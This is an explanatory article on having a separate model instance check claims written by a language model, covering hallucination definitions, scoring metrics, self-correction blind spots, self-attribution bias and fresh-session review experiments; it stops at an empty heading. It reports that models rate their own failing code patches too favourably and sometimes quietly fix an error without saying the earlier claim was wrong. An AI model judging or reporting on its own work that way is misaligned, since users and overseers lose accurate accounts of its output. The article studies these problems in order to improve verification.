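# Using separate model instances to verify claims generated by language models

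## What does it mean for a separate model instance to check a claim?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Checking it by hand is slow, so many people use a language model for that too. The model can review its answer in the same conversation, or a separate instance can review it. An instance is one run of a model with its own input, so two separate instances can run the same model. The instance that writes the text is called the generator, and the instance that checks it is called the verifier.

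The verifier mostly looks for hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis in the available evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles when asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and three wrong dates when asked for his birthday.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' false claims to the way developers train and grade them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text that isn't labeled true or false. A large enough model learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. Many tests then reward guessing, because "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while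 "I don't know" always scores zero.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus definition. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term was used first in machine translation and then in summarization, where it described output that departed from the source text. A summary could hallucinate by adding a true fact that the document lacked. Later writers used the word for anything factually wrong. The paper gives the example of a model that has just received a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, but someone who studies general question answering might not. NIST, the US standards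 agency, prefers the term "confabulation", which in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also includes output that contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same context.

### What a chat model works from

A language model receives a chat as one long text, in which user turns hold what the person types and assistant turns hold the model's replies. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a popular library for running models, explains that software converts the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is. The model then continues the sequence. It writes a reply because the software has added a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead.

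The context is all the text available to a model when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. What the model retains from training is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets and that chatting does not change.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about Marie Curie, reads the answer and types "check that". The model needs the earlier question and answer to follow this instruction, but it doesn't keep them between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude from their own software, describes the interface as stateless, which means the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way. Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't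 have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go into the model's context.

A model that checks its own answer reads it as text in an assistant turn. On newer Claude models, the reasoning that preceded the answer also stays in the context by default. The assistant marker doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, since Anthropic lets programmers insert assistant turns that Claude didn't write.

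A session is one continuous conversation whose earlier turns stay in the context. A fresh session has a new context that contains none of the conversation in which the text was written. Because the weights are the same and the earlier text is gone, the model has no memory of that conversation. Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review* that it makes no difference whether a second or a year has passed between the two sessions.

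In consumer products, a new chat may not be separate from earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps when it answers in a new chat. Even a "temporary" chat can use existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" setting that turns this off if the user selects it before sending the first message, although OpenAI reserves some limited use of earlier conversations for safety purposes. Anyone who opens a new ChatGPT window to get an unprejudiced check should probably use that setting, because the model may otherwise draw on the old conversation.

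### Four arrangements, three ingredients

A verifier's judgment depends on its context, its weights and any outside evidence it receives. The four common arrangements differ in which of these they change.

| Arrangement | Context | Weights | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same session | The whole conversation stays | Same | None added |
| Same model, fresh session | New: only what someone passes on | Same | None added |
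| Different model | Usually new | Different | None added |
| Any of these with evidence | As in the arrangement chosen | As in the arrangement chosen | Documents, search results or tool output |

In self-review, such as when a user types "are you sure?" under an answer, the verifier has everything the generator had, plus the answer and the new instruction.

Checking a text in a fresh session removes the earlier conversation from the model's context. In Song's protocol, a user and a model produce a text in one session. The user then pastes only the final text into a new session, with a standard prompt that asks about factual accuracy, internal contradictions, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and missing material. The findings are used to revise the text. Song also tries a version in which the new session receives the original request along with the text, and the two versions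 should be treated separately. In both versions, a fresh session cannot supply a fact that the model's weights lack.

A different model has different weights and normally starts with a new context, so a comparison between self-review and review by a second model changes at least two things at once. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separates "context independence" from "model independence" for this reason, and adds that a model from another developer may still have learned from the same data. The second model may also be more or less capable than the first. A programmer could change the weights but keep the context by pasting the entire conversation into another company's model.

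The verifier can also differ from the generator to varying degrees. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of a larger or smaller model in the same family (such as one Llama3 model checking another), and those of a model from an unrelated family.

Only outside evidence reliably adds information from beyond a model's training. This evidence might be an encyclopedia page, search results or the output of a program that the verifier runs. A user can combine it with any of the other arrangements, for example by pasting a source into the original chat and asking for a check there, or by giving the source to a different model.

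Research terms blur these distinctions. Lu and colleagues call it "self-verification" when a model judges its own solutions, but their verifier receives only the problem and the proposed answer, so it is the same model in a fresh session. "External feedback" is even less precise, since the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to other trained models, software tools and knowledge sources alike. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) more clearly defines "intrinsic" self-correction as models generating feedback on their own responses, but its "external information" still includes feedback from stronger models as well as search engines and code execution. A reader who learns only that external feedback helped in an experiment can't tell whether the verifier could consult a document or had only another model's opinion.

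### A short answer about Marie Curie

A claim is a single statement that evidence could show to be true or false. This invented answer contains three claims: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, and she kept a cat named Radium."

Now give the job to a verifier in a fresh session with evidence. Its context holds an instruction, a source and the claims. The instruction might read: "Judge each claim using only the source below. Answer confirmed, contradicted or unsupported, and copy out the passage you relied on." The source is the biographical page Nobel Prize Outreach's *Marie Curie*. The claims arrive as a numbered list, with "she" replaced by "Marie Curie" so that each one makes sense alone (a full pipeline has more steps than this). The question that prompted the answer is absent, and so is any sign of who wrote it. A competent verifier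 returns something like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Passage in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Confirmed | "Born: 7 November 1867, Warsaw" |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | Contradicted | "Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911" |
| Marie Curie kept a cat named Radium | Unsupported | None |

A claim is confirmed if the evidence consulted supports it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence does neither. Papers often call these verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Some use only two labels, with "not supported" covering both contradicted and unsupported claims.

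Even in this easy example, a careless verifier that looked for matching words could make mistakes. The Nobel page mentions radium several times and gives 1910 as the year Curie produced it as a pure metal. The verifier could find "1910" near Curie's name and pass the false date, or find "radium" and treat it as partial support for the claim about the cat. Asking the verifier for the passage lets anyone who reads the output see such a mistake.

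The cat example also shows how much a verdict depends on the source. The Nobel page doesn't mention a pet, but a short official biography could easily leave one out. Curie may therefore have had the cat even though the claim is "unsupported", and a longer biography might confirm or contradict it. Given this source, Liu and colleagues would mark the claim "unknown" and not count it as a hallucination, because they use that word only for claims that are false according to the chosen reference. Under the broader definition, the claim is a hallucination because the generator stated it as fact without support. Real claims are often vaguer or only partly right, so choosing between the verdicts takes more care.

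If the verifier had received no source, it could have compared the claims only with what it retained from training. That may well include the date of a famous prize. If it retained nothing about the cat, that would reflect what it was trained on and give little evidence about whether the claim about Curie's household is true.

### Scoring a verifier

To measure how good a verifier is, someone has to establish the right verdicts independently and compare them with the verifier's. Suppose human checkers review a document's 100 claims and decide that 20 should be flagged because they are contradicted or unsupported, while 80 are sound. The verifier flags 24 claims, of which 16 are bad and 8 are sound. It has missed 4 bad claims and correctly passed 72 sound ones.

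| Measure | What it is the share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flagged claims that deserved the flag | 16 of 24 = 67% |
| Recall | Bad claims that the verifier flagged | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False acceptance rate | Bad claims that the verifier passed | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False alarm rate | Sound claims that the verifier flagged | 8 of 80 = 10% |

Recall and the false acceptance rate always add up to 100%, since the verifier either flags a bad claim or passes it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 73% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs when they are far apart, so a verifier that flagged every claim would not have a high F1, because its recall would be 100% but its precision only 20%.

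Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same verifier checks a cleaner document, with 20 bad claims among 1,000, and its false acceptance and false alarm rates stay the same, it catches 16 of the bad claims but also flags 10% of the 980 sound ones, which is 98 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to 14%, so about six in seven flags are groundless. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. The verifier's accuracy is 89.8%, while a program that never flags anything scores 98%. In its teaching material on these measures, Google advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare.

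Not every study can report all the measures. When a reviewer returns an open-ended list of problems in a document with planted errors, as in Song's experiments, nobody has counted the sound claims. Calculating a false alarm rate requires that count, but precision, recall and F1 can be calculated without it.

The term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors, depending on what counts as a positive. In Google's example of a spam filter, the positive is the flag, so the false positive rate is the rate of false alarms. For Lu and colleagues, the positive is acceptance, so the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. "False acceptance" avoids this ambiguity. It is similar to NIST's biometric term *false accept rate (FAR)*, which is the proportion of false identity claims that a system wrongly confirms.

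## Why does a model tend to confirm its own text within one session?

A model often keeps a wrong answer when asked to check what it has just written. Song reports that Huang and colleagues found models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made it worse. A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction that relied on feedback from prompting the model itself, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could fix an error when shown where it was, but could not find it themselves.

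*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can evidently correct an error it hasn't detected, presumably because it solves the problem again and gets a different answer. A DeepSeek model was the most accurate of the three, at 94%, but corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. This may be because the few errors a strong model makes are likely to be hard to correct.

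A model that fails to correct itself may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, in which case a fresh session with the same weights won't help much. Or it may have the knowledge but not apply it to its own text, in which case moving the text to another context might be enough for the model to notice the mistake.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Self-Correction Bench*, a study since revised, by putting the same wrong answer, such as "3" for "1 + 1", in one of two places. In the external condition, the error is in the user's turn and the model replies in a new turn. In the internal condition, the error is at the start of the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. The wording is identical, so a model that corrects the error in the user's turn has the knowledge to correct it in its own. In Tsui's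 example, the model explains to the user that the answer is 2, but when the "3" is in its own turn, it stops without correcting it.

Tsui measures the gap with this formula:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model's final answer is right. A blind spot of 0 means the model is equally accurate whether the error is in the user's turn or its own, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997 = 0.572, or 57.2%.

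The benchmark has three datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first. Its last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Items | Errors | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn + "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
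| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into grade-school math solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Genuine mistakes from models' math solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. It averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui could test few closed models because most don't let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%.

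Nobody asks the model to check anything in the internal condition, so it has to correct the error unprompted in the middle of a turn. A user who types "are you sure?" opens a new turn and asks for a review. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often same-session review fails. Tsui also cautions that it doesn't show how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

### What makes the blind spot shrink

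Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to turn a next-word predictor into an assistant. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include mistakes followed by corrections. Tsui counted "correction markers", words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in several public datasets. In five datasets of ordinary chat examples, the median example contained none. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170.

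A count like this shows only a correlation, so Tsui also changed the training. Further training on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 76.0%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting users, which partly happened here. On the grade-school problems, accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, which accounts for most of the change. Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with math, so the model seems to have picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than learned new math.

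Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on.

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. It brought Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning turned off to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning on. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment can't measure how often "Wait" would cause a false alarm by leading a model to abandon a right answer.

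Tsui also recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token of each error. The average difference between the two conditions gave what Tsui calls a "conversational-role direction", which was similar across the three datasets. Tsui then shifted the activations toward the user-turn side while the model processed an error in its own turn. On the grade-school problems, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. When the error was in the user's turn, Llama scored 65.2% and Qwen 89.5%, so at this strength the shift closed only part of the gap. "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

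### Most natural errors survive the move

Those results all come from errors that the models didn't make themselves. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and not corrected, then showed each model its own errors as text from the user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. For factual errors, the rate was 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B (76 errors) and 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B (130 errors).

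Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch but missed in its own output. They also suggest a limit to how much moving the text to the user's turn can help. A model can easily recognize a planted error because it is often one the model would never have made. A model's own errors are more likely to come from gaps in its knowledge, and moving the text doesn't fill those gaps. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. A verifier also has an easier task, because it only needs to flag an error, not correct it. Even so, roughly nine in ten of these models' natural errors remained after the move, so the planted-error results seem to overstate what a fresh session can catch.

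### When someone does ask for a check

Chen and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate result into a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the model failed to correct it unprompted. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, a request missing from Tsui's internal condition. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the wrong claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in a block labeled as memory. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

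Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the claim in 53.3% of tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 93.3% when it also appeared as a user message. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B's flagging rate rose from 0% to 60% with a user message and to 86.7% with the memory label. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, most with 30 problems each. At least one new label produced a significant gain in ten of them, and the largest gain in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

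The share of correct final answers did not change significantly. Often the model recalculated the result and continued with the right number without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. That may be fine for someone who only wants the final number, but a verifier is supposed to flag the false claim.

Chen and colleagues argue that the claim must be a separate object that the model can name and reject, a property they call "addressability". Their tests on Qwen2.5-72B partly support this. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Setting the claim apart with brackets or neutral tags raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%, so both the separation and the label seem to matter. A general warning that previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to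 3.3%. When checking an answer in the original chat, it is probably better to quote a specific claim back to the model than to ask whether it is sure.

Computer code allows a stricter check, because a patch (a proposed change to a program) either passes its tests or fails them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate their correctness on a ten-point scale. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

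| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New context, with the patch in the user's turn | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Same session, in the turn after the patch | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same turn as the patch | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The ratings became less reliable mainly because models gave higher scores to patches that failed, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to judge the same work more favorably when the conversation's layout implies that the model produced it.

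The effect was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's previous turn and had Claude rate them, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking system on a fixed set of other models' code could therefore conclude that it works, then see it do worse on its own code.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference in tests by Khullar and colleagues, which used ratings of security risk rather than correctness. When the patch was in the user's turn, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed it to the same model, to another model or to nobody. Ratings shifted much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn. For these security ratings, allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason at greater length had no consistent effect on the bias.

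The evidence is weaker for question answering, which is closer to fact-checking. In multiple-choice tests, models raised their rating of an option after choosing it. For open-ended answers, the bias was modest and inconsistent. Khullar and colleagues also report that models usually judged essays less harmful when the conversation presented the essays as the models' own, but in the paper's ranking of ten models on that task, only three became more lenient and seven became harsher. The researchers had expected a weaker effect on this task because the models were mostly judging text they had not written. Few tests have measured how lenient a model is toward its own factual prose.

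These findings help explain why the two kinds of experiment seem to give conflicting results. Tsui found a large effect with errors that the models hadn't written, while Khullar and colleagues found almost none when a model rated another model's patches. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating in a new turn, and that request may be enough to make a model examine unfamiliar text, even when the text appears in the model's own turn. The request doesn't seem to be enough when the model did write the text.

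### Which explanation fits?

The oldest explanation is that a model's later text tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that first word was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said 9,677 was not prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

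Zhang and colleagues named this pattern "hallucination snowballing". They suggested that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text consistently, but did not test this explanation. The recognition rates may also overstate how well the models recognize wrong claims. Every claim put to them was wrong, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in longer answers from newer models. Across Qwen3 models of increasing size, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the largest model, with eight billion parameters, the probability rose from about 29% to about 50%. Difficult topics alone could produce such clusters, so Chakrabarti also examined just the answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims,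 and the effect remained. The model's uncertainty about its next word rose at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token, so the text that followed showed little sign of the problem.

Chakrabarti then used a stronger model to adjust the weaker model's word choices as it wrote, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. This is evidence that choices made during writing affect later claims. It is less clear that the earlier false claim caused the later ones, because the stronger model may have contributed its own knowledge. Both studies concern how a model continues a text, and neither tests whether the same commitment makes a model more likely to accept its own errors when a user asks it to review what it wrote.

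The training-data explanation has the best support, because Tsui changed the training and the blind spot shrank. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy in 2023, training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a right one. But this explanation covers only part of the problem. Reasoning models learn from many corrections and show almost no blind spot in Tsui's test, yet Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in them. Learning to correct course while writing apparently doesn't make a model evaluate its finished work fairly.

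*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers a possible reason why it matters whether a model actually wrote the text. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. Chat models had three to four times lower entropy on text they had generated than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B had lower entropy on its own answers than on other answers wherever they appeared, and the lowest when its own answers were in the assistant's turn. The version without chat training showed no such difference. G. and Lindsey could also raise or lower the model's entropy by altering its internal signal of how surprising the last token was, so this signal has a causal effect on entropy.

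This matches what Khullar and colleagues found in code, where the bias was greatest when a model had written the text and the text appeared in the model's own turn. But G. and Lindsey never asked a model to find an error, and a model can be sure of the next word without judging the statement to be true. The effect of model size doesn't fit well either. Entropy didn't drop in models of about two billion parameters and dropped most at about 70 billion, while in the question-answering tests smaller models tended to shift their ratings more. For now, the idea that low entropy causes self-confirmation is a conjecture.

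In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. A matrix J describes how the state at one step responds to a small change in the state before it, and multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives F = J₁J₂…J_T. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. If F acts repeatedly on a disturbance, the disturbance fades when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's strength κ exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

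The two claims don't work together. Whenever ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold rules nothing out in this range. They check it against "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot, although they report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for the two text models that had one. Their proof also derives an upper limit on κ but presents it as a lower limit. More fundamentally, the theory treats an error in the user's turn as ordinary input and an error in the model's turn as an internal disturbance, but both reach the model as tokens in its context.

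The measurements that Petrova and Vejsiu report also raise doubts. For their four text models, they give an average blind spot of 64.5% without intervention and 6.9% with "Wait". These figures match Tsui's averages for 14 models, but the four individual results listed elsewhere in Petrova and Vejsiu's paper average about 36%.

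## How much does a fresh session help, and what should the verifier see?

If a model tends to repeat or defend text in its context, an obvious remedy is to remove that text before asking for a check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In their method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's facts, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft using what it has found. In one example, ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. When it is asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston, and the final list omits both.

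### Answering without the draft

The variants of the method differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers its own questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested them with Llama 65B on four tasks: listing people by profession and birthplace (checked against Wikidata), listing members of Wikipedia categories, answering short factual questions, and writing biographies. The biography score is the share of facts that another model, using retrieved documents, judged supported.

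| Variant | In view while answering | Wikidata lists (precision) | Category lists (precision) | Short answers (F1) | Biographies (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | 17% | 12% | 39% | 55.9% |
| Joint | Draft and questions | 29% | 15% | 46% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | Questions only | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | One question at a time | 32% | 22% | 48% | 63.7% |
| Factored, then compared with the draft | One question at a time | – | – | – | 71.4% |

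Hiding the draft helped on every task, which fits Dhuliawala and colleagues' explanation that a model that can see its draft is likely to copy the draft's mistakes into its answers. Llama 65B wasn't trained as a chat assistant, so this copying, unlike Tsui's blind spot, probably doesn't depend on whose turn the text is in.

But hiding the draft accounts for only part of the gain. On the Wikidata lists, precision rose by 12 points when the model answered its verification questions with the draft still in view, and by 7 more when the draft was hidden. On the biographies, the largest gain came from an extra step in which the model explicitly compared each answer with the draft. That step can also flag errors that aren't there. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the step with a draft that dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845 and a verification answer that dates Texas's secession from Mexico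 to 1836. They treat this as an inconsistency, but both dates are right.

The method works when a model can recall a fact but fails to use it while writing. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. These percentages measure different things, since naming a politician born in Boston is harder than recalling where a particular politician was born, but the method works by asking the easier question.

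Much of the improvement came from deletion. The two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names in a Wikidata list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct content. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score suggests that supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

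Newer models have gained much less in a harder setting. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran all four steps on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Among answers that gave a value, the error rate for molecular formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) it went from 31.3% to 29.5%, and for the symmetry groups of crystals from 5.8% to 6.0%. When a program instead looked up the formulas in a database and gave the model the correct value wherever its answer disagreed, the formula error rate fell to 4%.

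The models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds, but they got 58% wrong for the most recently catalogued ones. Asking for a new drug's formula separately won't help a model that never learned it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise objects that Chain-of-Verification may validate wrong answers when it has no external data. The type of task probably matters too, because a model can improve a list by deleting doubtful names but can't correct a single wrong formula that way.

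### Song's fresh-session experiment

In Chain-of-Verification, the model chooses which facts to question, while in Cross-Context Review, a fresh session receives the whole text and has to find the problems itself. Song tested Cross-Context Review on 30 Korean texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a calendar function that counted Saturdays as business days, or a script that credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

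| Condition | What the reviewer saw | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Average F1 | p-value against the fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Text only | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% | 28.6% | – |
| Same session, one review | Whole conversation | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session with request | Text and original request | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | Conversation and first review | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

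The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equivalent, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only the result for the second same-session review is significant by that standard. The fresh session and the single same-session review each found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors. The fresh session scored slightly higher because it listed fewer other problems, 3.1 per text compared with 4.2.

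The first version of the paper made broader claims. It reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives in the first run, the only one Song had tested, and that this ranking held in every run. The fresh session actually came first only in the first run. Song later found that 92% of the finding descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so no one can confirm that they are unedited model output. The second version excludes this run, which had an unusually low F1 of 19.4%. The exclusion shrinks the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review from 4.1 points to 1.5. If the run were included, the fresh session would be significantly better than all three alternatives. The other runs also lack raw model output, and Song calls them unverified rather than clean.

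Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found numerical inconsistencies in a draft, and another found that 7 of its 15 references had invented co-authors or wrong initials. Even so, the first version attributed figures to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper. A verifier has to open the cited source to catch that kind of error reliably.

The corrected figures are still uncertain. They come from one author, one model and one language, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A program scored the findings by comparing their location and keywords with the answer key, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It gave credit for a matching line number even if the finding described a different problem, and it counted real defects that Song hadn't planted as false positives. Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, so they may have lost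 credit when the program compared them with Korean keywords.

The choice of matching program can affect scores more than the choice of session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 texts with a program that handled Korean word endings better, and the score for a single fresh-session review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%. This nine-point rise is six times the gap between the fresh session and the single same-session review, and Song attributes it to the program rather than to better reviews.

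The same follow-up makes the one significant result harder to interpret. A second same-session review differs from a fresh one in its context, but it is also a repeat, and its prompt told the reviewer to concentrate on parts it hadn't yet criticized. In the follow-up, F1 fell from 37.6% for one review to 26.3% for the combined findings of two, even though the second review took place in another fresh session without access to the first. Part of this drop arises because Song's precision measure penalizes duplicate findings, but false findings also rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per text. Some of the harm that Song attributes to staying in the same session may therefore come from asking for a second review.

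### Why is the gain so small?

Song's small difference may not conflict with the larger effects that Tsui and Khullar and colleagues measured when they moved text out of the model's own turn. The prompts that Song published with the later study of other models as reviewers put the text in a user turn even in the same-session condition, after the conversation that had produced it. Song didn't record whether the sessions received those prompts. If they did, the experiment tested the effect of the earlier conversation, not the effect of moving text out of the model's own turn.

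The experiments differ in other ways that could have reduced the gain. Song asked for a review in every condition, while Tsui measured whether models would correct an error unprompted. Claude also added Song's errors to finished texts in separate sessions, whereas self-attribution bias is strongest for work the model has just written. If the original conversation still contained the unaltered text, the same-session reviewer might have found errors by comparing the two versions, though this is speculation.

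The overlap between reviews gives some direct evidence that removing the conversation did little to change which errors the model found. Two fresh-session reviews both found, on average, 52.2% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. For a fresh-session review paired with a same-session one, the figure was 59.9%.

Song detected no reliable advantage for a fresh session over a single same-session review. This doesn't rule one out, since the fresh session's F1 varied by 13.5 points between runs. The explanations for the small gap are conjectures, because Song didn't vary the turn, the instruction and the origin of the errors separately. The gap could be larger for natural errors if the model is more likely to accept mistakes it actually made, or smaller because many natural errors come from missing knowledge.

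### What accumulates in a long conversation

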